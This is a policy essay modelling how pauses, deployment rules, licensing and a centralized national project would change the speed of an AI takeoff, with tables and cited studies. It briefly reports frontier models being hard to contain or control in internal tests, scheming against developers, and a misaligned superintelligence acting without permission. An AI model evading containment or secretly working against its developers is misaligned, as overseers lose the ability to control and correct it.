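A year-long pause affects the takeoff differently depending on whether it comes just before or just after the Automated Coder, even if it halts the same research. The earlier pause ends before the takeoff starts, while the later one is part of the takeoff and gives courts and legislatures a year in which they can respond to an Automated Coder that already exists. The table compares twelve-month pauses in Gan's equation, assuming that developers return to full speed at the end, and counts the months of a pause toward the takeoff if they fall within it.

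| Start of the pause | Compute during the pause | Delay to the Automated Coder | Length of takeoff | Time from the halfway point to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 0 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Just before the Automated Coder | Keeps growing | 12 | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| Just before the Automated Coder | Frozen | 12 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Just after the Automated Coder | Keeps growing | 0 | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| Just after the Automated Coder | Frozen | 0 | 30.0 | 2.9 |
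| Halfway through the capability range | Keeps growing | 0 | 28.6 | 13.5 |
| Halfway through the capability range | Frozen | 0 | 30.0 | 14.9 |

A pause before the takeoff postpones it without lengthening it, and shortens it if compute keeps growing. A pause during the takeoff lengthens it in every case. If compute grows, a pause at the start adds only about five months, while one at the halfway point adds nearly eleven, because the developer has less of the takeoff left in which to catch up. The later pause also gives people who react to visible danger more than a year to do so, instead of less than three months. That extra time is a strong governance reason to pause later, even where Gan's risk calculation favors an earlier date.

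Governments could also prevent the catch-up by controlling how the pause ends. After a one-year pause, a law could limit capability research to 12.5% of compute. That share lets a developer follow its original path in Gan's plan for meeting both a ceiling and a deadline.

This becomes much harder after a long pause. Five years of growth would shrink the permitted research share to about 0.05%. A company that secretly used 1% of its compute for capability research would then be using twenty times the permitted amount and advancing about four and a half times as fast as intended. No auditor could reliably catch so small a share, so a pause of several years needs to limit the growth of compute while it lasts. It also needs to limit unused methods if the later takeoff is to be as slow as the one it replaced.

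## Deployment rules and slow adoption

Caps, floors and pauses restrict how developers build AI. Governments more often regulate how people sell and use products and services. For example, drugs need approval, lawyers need a license, and driverless cars need a permit. Such deployment rules can affect an AI takeoff in three ways. If they reduce sales, developers may have less money for chips, which slows capability takeoff. If they keep AI out of clinics, courtrooms or factories, they slow impact takeoff directly. And if they apply only to public release, developers can keep using unreleased models for research, so outsiders see little of the takeoff until late.

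### Revenue and compute

Developers buy chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue later. A rule that shrinks the market for AI should therefore slow the growth of compute. But it also frees chips, because a developer with fewer customers needs less compute to serve them.

In Gan's calibration, customers use 45% of a developer's compute. Suppose a licensing law halves that use from the first day of the takeoff. A developer that moves the idle chips to research raises research's share of its compute from 50% to 72.5%. Suppose also that the lost revenue slows growth, so compute doubles every eight months instead of every six. The table applies Gan's equation to each effect.

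| Effect of the law | Length of takeoff (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0 |
| Idle chips move to research | 16.0 |
| Compute doubles every eight months | 19.9 |
| Both | 17.5 |

With these numbers, the law shortens the takeoff by about two weeks. A larger loss of revenue would reverse the result. If compute doubled only once a year, the takeoff would last 19.6 months even with the extra research.

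The speedup also comes first, because a developer can reassign idle chips quickly, while a fall in revenue reduces compute only after the chips on order have arrived and the data centers under construction have opened. A law that shrinks the market years before the takeoff would have time to reduce the stock of chips, but part of its effect would then be to delay the Automated Coder. Investors might also spend less as soon as they expected the law to pass. A government that wanted only the slowing effect could also cap the research share, which would stop developers from moving the idle chips to research.

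### Adoption in medicine, law and industry

The effect on impact takeoff is easier to predict. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for discovery and six for clinical trials. If AI makes discovery a hundred times faster and the trials stay the same, the drug still takes just over six years. Further improvements in AI would save at most two more weeks, while a reform that halved the length of trials would save three years.

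Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, the decision to adopt those products, and the products' spread through the economy. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models (an invention), which led to AI code editors (a product), which individuals have begun using to make simple apps (early adoption). Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and they reject fast-takeoff scenarios.

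In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a period of faster progress. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. They place themselves between two camps. The first camp, which includes many AI chief executives, expects superintelligence to remove all bottlenecks. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption, so they concentrate on slowing capabilities. The second camp treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and tries to limit adoption.

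Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers or banning legal advice from AI. They also ask how clinical trials could become faster without losing their purpose. They think institutions control the speed of impact, but they don't conclude that governments should make adoption as slow as possible.

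The position is strongest for effects that require a customer, a permit or a building. It is weaker for AI research itself, because a developer can use a new model to help build the next one without persuading an outside institution, such as a hospital or a court, to adopt it.

### The gap between internal and public models

Laws that regulate only public release can make this difference larger, because the developer's researchers keep working with the newest model while everyone else waits. A large difference seems to exist already, although no law caused it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Mills also reports that many employees no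 longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Suppose a law requires a six-month review before a company can release a model to the public but doesn't restrict internal use. The table shows the capability of the company's best internal model and the best publicly available model during Gan's 18-month takeoff, measured on his index from 0 to 1.

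| Months since the Automated Coder | Best internal model | Best public model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The delay is always six months, but the gap in capability grows because progress accelerates. The public still sees an 18-month takeoff, six months late. This matters a great deal for reactive levers, because a legislature that held off until the public could use a model from the halfway point of the range would not act before month 21, three months after the takeoff had ended inside the company.

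A law that barred the release of any model above a certain level of capability would have a more abrupt effect. If the developer finished its takeoff and the government then lifted the ban, the public would receive 18 months of progress in a day. The effects would still take time to spread, but people would have had no chance to learn from the intermediate models. A government could reduce the surprise by requiring companies to report what their internal models can do, which would not force anyone to release a dangerous model.

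### Small economic effects before a fast takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks something like this could happen to the whole economy. In his view, regulation can keep AI out of most industries while capabilities advance, so world output could stay close to its usual trend until a capability takeoff is over. He accepts that the underlying process may be continuous but says its effects need not look smooth to people. He points out that September 11 did not have to be preceded a year earlier by a smaller attack with a small plane.

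In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander recounts a rival prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. He reasoned that developers will have very powerful AI before they have incredibly powerful AI, and that people will use the very powerful AI in the meantime. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

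Strict deployment rules could make Christiano's prediction fail even if he were right about the technology. If capabilities rose gradually over ten years but the law kept AI out of housing, medicine and transport, output might never double in four years before the restrictions broke down. Economic growth is therefore a poor measure of capability takeoff in a heavily regulated economy. Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that when AI first became able to disempower humanity, it would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its use in AI research.

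Yudkowsky and Narayanan therefore both expect rules and institutions to hold back the use of AI, but they disagree about whether those institutions would still be in control once AI far exceeded human experts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to remain in control and keep deciding how AI is used. If Yudkowsky is right, a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's permission to act, so slow adoption would have hidden the danger without reducing it.

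### Evidence that would separate the two views

Slow economic growth can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect it for the next few years. Evidence from inside AI companies would be more useful. If capabilities began improving several times faster while adoption hardly changed, that would show that bottlenecks in the wider economy don't restrain AI research. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is weak evidence of this, though Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid improvement.

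Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts concern open-ended work. They see a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. Their project CRUX tests AI on long, messy tasks, and in its first results, expert reviewers rejected the frontier agents' research papers. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If agents began to produce good open-ended research, and companies' progress sped up without more staff or chips, one of the main reasons to expect a bottleneck inside AI companies would disappear. If agents kept improving on checkable tasks while the overall pace of research leveled off, their view would gain support.

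A third kind of evidence would come from releasing a much stronger model into industries with different rules. If it transformed lightly regulated work within months but left medicine and law almost unchanged, legal rules would be what was slowing adoption. If change was slow everywhere, habits and organizations would be the more likely cause. Neither result would show directly whether institutions could restrain a superintelligence. Governments would get proof of Yudkowsky's scenario only when it was too late to act, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

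### Measurements from software and science

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, since developers adopted AI early and few laws stop them from publishing what they make. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, combining public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, whose activity over the previous twelve weeks was similar. They then compared how the two developers' output changed, and checked the method on tools that don't use AI.

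The next table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to a project.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
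| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote seventeen times as much code but released only 30% more software. More new apps appeared overall on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users needed time to find them, but the data can't show which.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with further effort, such as human review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the output below it rises by 1%. If AI provides unlimited output below and nothing else changes, the stage's own output grows by a factor of at most

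(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.25 and θ at 1/2, the limit is 1.26, so even infinitely fast coding would raise output at the next stage by only 26%. With θ at 0.9, the limit is 2.15.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar bottleneck in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. This supports the GitHub result with data on work inside companies, most of which doesn't appear in public projects.

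In science, the evidence relies more on self-reports. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialized AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The bottleneck seems to have moved toward physical experiments and checking results. Codreanu, who works at Google, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do well.

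The survey had no comparison group, and scientists may misjudge how much time they save. However, OpenAI's data are consistent with the survey's findings. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but that figure measures only their expectations.

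### Why the adoption studies don't measure takeoff speed

The researchers collected their data before a takeoff had begun, so these studies measure how much more people produced with the AI tools of the time, not how fast AI itself improves during a takeoff. The limits the researchers found come largely from the time people spend reviewing code and running experiments. An Automated Coder would also take over the reviewing. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease some of the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

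A training method is useful to an AI company as soon as it works in an experiment, whereas a new app has to attract users first. Software research also doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. It does have to wait for compute, and neither the GitHub study nor the Google survey examined that delay.

The results are still a reason not to infer the pace of AI research from the amount of code AI writes. If some stages of AI research depend on human work, as in ordinary software development, even a huge increase in coding might speed up the research only modestly until AI takes over those stages too. Progress could jump when the last human bottleneck disappears. The estimates are therefore compatible with a slow start followed by a fast takeoff.

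The studies also don't compare places with different deployment rules. Developers on GitHub generally need no license to publish an app, yet their releases grew far less than their code, so delays can be long even without regulation. A new rule slows impact takeoff only if it causes more delay than the existing bottlenecks, and repealing a rule may achieve little if human review would take just as long.

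### Releasing models before using them for research

The nine-month minimum age for research models would probably lead developers to release each model before using it for research. A law could also require this order directly, by barring developers from using a model for AI research until they had offered it to the public.

Requiring developers to release a model before using it for research delays research feedback by as long as release takes. If a developer could release a model on the day it finished training, the requirement would hardly slow research. A six-month review before release would work like a six-month minimum age. In Gan's equation, the capability takeoff would then last 23.8 months instead of 18, and the second half of the capability range would take 5.3 months instead of 2.9.

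It also gives developers a strong reason to release models they would otherwise hold back. A company that thought its newest model was dangerous would have to choose between slower research and a risky release, and pressure from competitors might lead it to choose the release. Criminals could then misuse the model, and rivals could train their own models on its answers. Releasing models sooner would also bring in revenue, some of which would pay for more chips.

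If the employees in Mills's report are right that some models are too dangerous ever to release, developers could never use those models for research. In the extreme case, no model stronger than the Automated Coder would pass review, which would have the same effect as freezing research models at that level. In Gan's calibration, such a freeze lengthens the takeoff to about 30 months. An exception for dangerous models would avoid this but would exempt the models that speed up research most.

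Lawmakers would also have to define release. Otherwise, a company could offer its best model at a price nobody would pay, or sell a weakened version under the same name. As a compromise, lawmakers could count a model as released once government testers and a group of vetted companies have access to it. This would limit misuse and still let regulators see what the model could do, although voters would have to rely on what the testers told them.

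## Whether a single central project makes takeoff more abrupt

A government could centralize AI development, so that a single project does all the frontier training in its country or alliance. Even strict common rules for several companies would not amount to centralization, because the companies would keep separate chips, staff and secrets and still compete within the limits.

People have proposed a central project both to speed up AI development and to control it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together, alongside an international AI agency and limits on who may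 import advanced chips.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, lists ways that centralizing could speed up or slow down AI development and finds the net effect unclear. Davidson and Hadshar count both merging the existing projects and shutting down all but the leader as centralization. One critic objected that very strict regulation also amounts to centralization, since one body then decides who may train what. Davidson and Hadshar replied that they use the word only when a single project does all the pretraining.

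### Pooled chips and secrets

Suppose three equal developers would each take 18 months to get through a takeoff at full speed, and a government merges them on the day the Automated Coder arrives. The merged project has three times the compute that each of them had alone. If it still puts half of its compute into capability research, Gan's takeoff equation gives

T = 12 · log₂[1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / √3] ≈ 12.5 months

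The project reaches the halfway point of the capability range in 10.2 months instead of 15.1, and crosses the second half in 2.3 months instead of 2.9. To bring the takeoff back to 18 months, it would have to cut its research share from 50% to about 17%.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly progress responds to compute (ε). The calculation uses the square-root rule, ε = 1/2. The merged project would take 14.5 months if ε were 1/4 and 10.4 months if ε were 1.

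A real merger would also disrupt research while managers combined staff, code and data centers. Even if all capability research stopped for the first six months while chips kept accumulating, the takeoff would still last only 15.7 months. The stoppage would have to last almost ten months to cancel the time saved by pooling. Shutting down the leader's rivals would not by itself shorten the takeoff. If the closed companies' chips go to serving customers, the leader has no more compute than before and still needs 18 months.

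A merger also combines algorithmic secrets. Each company has probably found some methods that the others lack, and all three have used compute on the same experiments. If, for illustration, their combined methods doubled the work each chip could do, the takeoff would shorten further, to 9.7 months. Employees change companies and take ideas with them, so the true gain could be much smaller.

### State funding

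A government could also pay for more chips than private investors would. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The other founding members would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and all members would ban frontier training outside it.

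MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise. On current trends, he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a run ten times larger would cost about $10 trillion. Putting even $1 trillion into one project might be politically hard, so he would ideally start fairly soon. Governments could help by promising years ahead to buy large numbers of chips, commissioning power plants, and waiving environmental and zoning rules.

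No engineering study supports these multiples, which are examples for a proposal and describe the largest run rather than total compute. A merged project could triple its largest run just by pooling the chips that three companies already had. If state money also tripled the project's total compute from the first day, the takeoff would last 8.2 months, and with ten times the compute it would last 5.0 months. But governments would have to spend the money well before the takeoff, because data centers take so long to build.

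MacAskill accepts that his project would speed up AI development if it also gave the developer more control, including the ability to stop and start. In terms of takeoff, he would accept an earlier Automated Coder if the project then used its lead to move slowly through the dangerous period. He has since become more hesitant. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, he gives more weight to the possibility that the software intelligence explosion will be fairly muted and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

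### Fewer models in public

Competition pushes companies to release their best models, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a single project would lack this incentive, and a government that regarded the models as military secrets would have reasons to hide them.

The effect on impact takeoff could be large even with an ordinary delay before public release. If that delay were six months, the best public model would be at 0.21 on Gan's capability index when the merged project finished, compared with 0.29 at the end of an 18-month takeoff. A project with no competitors might wait much longer than six months, or release nothing until it had finished. Legislators and voters would then see little of the takeoff while it was happening.

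However, one commenter on the post argued that a single project could charge monopoly prices for its best models and pay its researchers less, which would leave it with more money and might bring AGI sooner. A reply defending the post pointed out that the project could sell weaker models at a large markup and keep the strongest for itself, earning the extra revenue without revealing its frontier capabilities to the public.

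A different design would avoid much of this. The central project would do only pretraining, safety testing and the further training these require, while more than five private companies would adapt its models and sell them. One body would control the pace of frontier training, and the public would still be able to use the intermediate models, as long as the project was required to give them to the companies promptly.

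### Racing among domestic developers

The main argument that centralization slows a takeoff is that it ends the race between companies in the same country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models this race. In the model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. A lab that devotes a larger share reaches top-expert-dominating AI sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. But faster research usually increases the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab, and each lab counts only its own part of the added danger.

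A lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the industry's total hazard by at least

Nd + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, d is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly a head start affects the prize (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs, π is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. With one lab, the part for the prize disappears and the threshold is just the discount rate.

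| Labs | Hazard reduction required per month of delay | Research share | Takeoff (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 |

In this model, ending competition lengthens the takeoff far more than pooling compute shortens it. Gan holds each lab's compute fixed as the number of labs changes, so he doesn't model a merger. But a lone lab with three times the chips would cut its research share to a third and arrive on the same date, since nothing else in its calculation would have changed.

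The exact figures are not very reliable. Gan chose κ so that three labs would put half their compute into research. Three labs would take 29.4 months if a head start mattered half as much, and 14.6 months if it mattered twice as much. The 69-month figure also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. At 25%, a lone lab would take about 48 months. The model also leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers along the way.

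The gain from having two labs instead of three is also uncertain. Gan's main version keeps the industry's total danger the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the threshold for two labs is 7.5%, only slightly below the 8.3% for three.

Foreign competition is also missing. An American project would still have a Chinese rival, so it wouldn't behave like the only lab in the world. If one Chinese developer raced on the same terms as three American ones, merging the Americans would reduce the number of labs from four to two and lengthen the takeoff from 14.6 months to 27.7. That is still a large slowdown, but much smaller than the one the table gives for a single lab.

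Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to modeling a merger, because they hold the industry's total resources fixed. With more firms, a larger share of those resources goes to speed and a smaller share to safety, so development is faster and riskier. They find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety first and operates alongside private companies. Those companies might respond by becoming more cautious, which would slow the race without centralizing development.

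Common rules could also remove the domestic race. Gan finds that if one rule sets the research share of all three labs to maximize their joint value, their takeoff lasts 69 months, the same as a lone lab's. The rule must bind all three, because if one lab alone cuts its research almost to zero, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and their takeoff still lasts just 20 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race in Gan's model either, because it commits them to safety audits but doesn't limit their speed.

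A government able to enforce common rules on AI companies can end most domestic racing without combining their chips in one project, which weakens the case for centralization as a way to slow AI. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar argument and add that competition sometimes pushes companies to publish safety research and scrutinize each other's systems. The case for merging projects is stronger if regulation would fail, which they acknowledge it might.

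### One place to apply a brake

Stopping one project is easier than stopping several, because fewer people have to agree and nobody in the same country can overtake the project while it waits. One commenter added that researchers at a central project who saw early signs of scheming (an AI secretly working against its developers) could study the problem before going further.

Pooling compute can leave more time for such a pause. The merged project in the example reaches the halfway point almost five months before the separate companies would. It could stop there for six months, resume at full speed and finish at month 17.8, about when the separate companies would have finished. People who react to visible danger would then have 7.6 months between the halfway point and the end instead of 2.9. MacAskill writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.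 His design gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches on the data centers.

However, a merged project needs a stricter limit to make takeoff last as long. If a law limits three separate companies to using 5% of their compute for capability research, takeoff lasts 33 months. Under the same limit, a merged project has three times as much research compute as each of those companies, and takeoff lasts 25 months.

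Whether the project would slow down depends on why the government created it. Davidson and Hadshar worry that if the aim was to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a bigger lead. Teams within the project might also race each other. Other designs include a slowdown in the agreement itself. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for the United States to pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses agreed capability thresholds, and use the month to draft treaties with other countries. Another paper in the series proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, and promoting useful ones such as forecasting.

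### Bureaucracy and the Manhattan Project

Bureaucracy could slow a central project without anyone deciding to slow it. Tripling compute makes research about 1.7 times as fast, so bad management would cancel the whole gain if it made the project's researchers 42% less productive. If management halves their productivity, the takeoff lasts 19.7 months.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, commented that Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important consideration, that centralization would probably slow progress massively. Another commenter listed many small decisions that determine a lab's speed, such as whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. A badly run organization with ten times the budget might make less progress than a well-run one. When there are several companies, the best-managed one can lead, but a country with one project has to rely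 on that project's management. Davidson and Hadshar had listed bureaucracy and reduced innovation as possible effects, but mainly as reasons the American lead over China might not grow. They replied that they don't favor untargeted slowness, because the world needs competent work on AI risk during the transition.

The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample, since a government program built an atomic bomb in about three years. Wentworth answers that before the project, almost no Western groups were working on a bomb and almost no money was going into one. That overstates the case a little, because Britain already had a bomb program, but AI still differs. The Manhattan Project funded work that private companies weren't doing, whereas a central AI project would take over a field in which several companies already spend enormous sums and have strong commercial reasons to hurry.

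The analogy works better for secrecy. The American public learned of the bomb program only when the United States bombed Hiroshima, so people outside it saw the results of years of progress all at once. The same might happen if a central AI project released nothing until it was finished.

Wentworth thinks nuclear fusion is a better comparison for the effect of centralization on an existing field. He says many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won most of the government funding for ever larger tokamaks (ring-shaped reactors that confine hot gas with magnets), after which progress became very slow. Another participant in the discussion disputed the cause, arguing that fusion needed better magnets, electronics and manufacturing, and that the field probably centralized because the problem was hard. A third replied that researchers could have tried newer superconductors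 in the 1990s but didn't, and that perhaps half of today's fusion companies use 1960s designs other than tokamaks. None of them offered a systematic history, so the example shows how a central funder could commit a whole field to one approach, but not how often this happens.

A merged AI project could scale up a known method very quickly but still be slow to find a replacement. That slowness would matter most if the existing method stopped working.

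Forethought prefers Intelsat to the Manhattan Project as a model for a central AGI project, because it thinks people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat's history also suggests that such a project may not keep its monopoly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatized it in 2001. These changes took decades, though, and a takeoff might last only months.

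### A wider range of speeds

When several companies compete, no single decision sets the pace. A company that slows down falls behind the others, and one that wants to go faster has only its own chips. The leaders of a central project can put a whole country's compute into research or stop research altogether, with no domestic competitor to offset their choice. Centralization therefore makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs more likely. The table applies Gan's equation to several versions of the merged project, with all figures in months.

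| Project | Whole takeoff | From the halfway point to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies at full speed | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Merged, with ten times the compute from state funding | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Merged, with three times the compute from state funding | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Merged, with combined methods that double the work of each chip | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Merged, with no other change | 12.5 | 2.3 |
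| Merged, with a six-month pause at the halfway point | 17.8 | 7.6 |
| Merged, with research productivity halved | 19.7 | 3.1 |
| Merged, with research limited to 5% of compute | 25.4 | 3.5 |

All the merged projects start with the same three companies. The differences come from funding, management and policy, which a government could partly settle in advance. Davidson and Hadshar likewise think the difference between good and bad versions of a central project matters much more than the choice between one project and several.

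Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is still that centralization would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. One critic thinks they underrate the danger of having many developers. He compares building each new AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned systems. He argues that because one bad draw could be catastrophic, the world should draw as few as possible. Davidson and Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one responsible lab could find a solution and share it with everyone. This dispute is more about safety than speed, but it affects what a government should want. Someone convinced by the urn argument might accept a faster takeoff in exchange for fewer attempts at building AGI.

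### A rival country's pace

An American central project could also change how fast China advances. Davidson and Hadshar think China might centralize too, try harder to steal American models, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

Chinese centralization alone would not necessarily cancel the American gain from centralizing. Parrack's compute estimates imply that if both countries pooled all their compute, the American advantage in research speed at equal capability would rise from about 1.9 times to three times. Both countries would advance faster, so the world would have less time even though the American lead might grow.

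Theft could reverse this. One critic of the post supposed that China would have a 50% chance of stealing models from a central project, but only a 33% chance against each of three companies if it had to divide its effort among them. It would then have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one company. Davidson and Hadshar agree that a central project would probably be harder to steal from, but they expect China to try harder and perhaps sooner. They also think the American government could protect two to five projects well.

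A central project that slowed down would also leave China with less to copy, and one that published little and kept its models secure would hold China back further. But a fast project with poor security could let China obtain much stronger models soon after they were built.

Secrecy makes restraint harder, because each side's restraint depends on what it can see of the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two competing firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a full stop to full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Both firms race if the hazard is low, but they can hold back without an outside enforcer if it is high enough. When one firm leads, it advances a certain distance beyond the safe level and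 then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

In one version of the model, firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. This makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A secret national project would create the same problem between countries. Even if its leaders intended to go slowly, China could not easily tell, and would have more reason to hurry.

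## National rules that set the pace of whole technologies

No government has yet tried to control the speed of an AI takeoff, but national rules in the United States have changed the pace of other technologies, including nuclear reactors, supersonic airliners, mobile telephones and new drugs. Officials wanted these rules to bring safety, quiet, competition and effective medicines, and slower progress was a side effect. People study these cases because the delays were long and a rule seemed the obvious cause, so the cases can show how a rule changes a technology's pace but not how often that happens.

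### Nuclear power

An American company needs a federal license to build or run a power reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has handled licensing since 1975. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count cited in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). Many of the guides applied to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. The 1971 Calvert Cliffs court ruling also forced regulators to revise their rules, which affected 88 reactors at various stages. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC stopped issuing licenses for a time and imposed hundreds of new requirements.

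The table gives Pielke's figures for four countries. Overnight cost, shown in 2010 dollars per kilowatt, is the cost of building a plant, excluding interest during construction.

| Country | Construction time (months) | Overnight cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40–60 in the 1960s, 150–200 by the late 1970s | Rose from about $1,000 to nearly $11,000 |
| France (900-megawatt series) | 65–90 | Rose modestly |
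| Japan | About 48 on average | $1,300–2,400 in the 1970s, $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s |
| South Korea | 50–58, then 72–79 for a larger design | Fell from $3,500 to $1,690, then rose to about $2,000 |

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, supplies most of the cost figures. American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

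Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out much of the cost of delay. Suppose a utility borrows at 8% a year and spends evenly throughout construction. Interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, and about 57% if it takes eleven. If the slower plant's overnight cost is 2.8 times as high, its total cost is about 3.6 times as high. Koomey and colleagues also pointed out that the South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and were not independently audited, and that the French figures leave out about €10 billion of engineering and other costs. In their reading, costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s on.

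People still disagree about how much regulation contributed to the rise in American reactor costs. The Breakthrough Institute, in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, blames it for two jumps. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, licensing stopped for about two years, and reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more. The second and larger jump followed Three Mile Island. Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident raised costs, partly through regulation, but they note that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it. They also blame competition and unsteady growth in electricity demand. The early cancellations don't rule out regulation as a cause, because some of the stricter rules were already in force.

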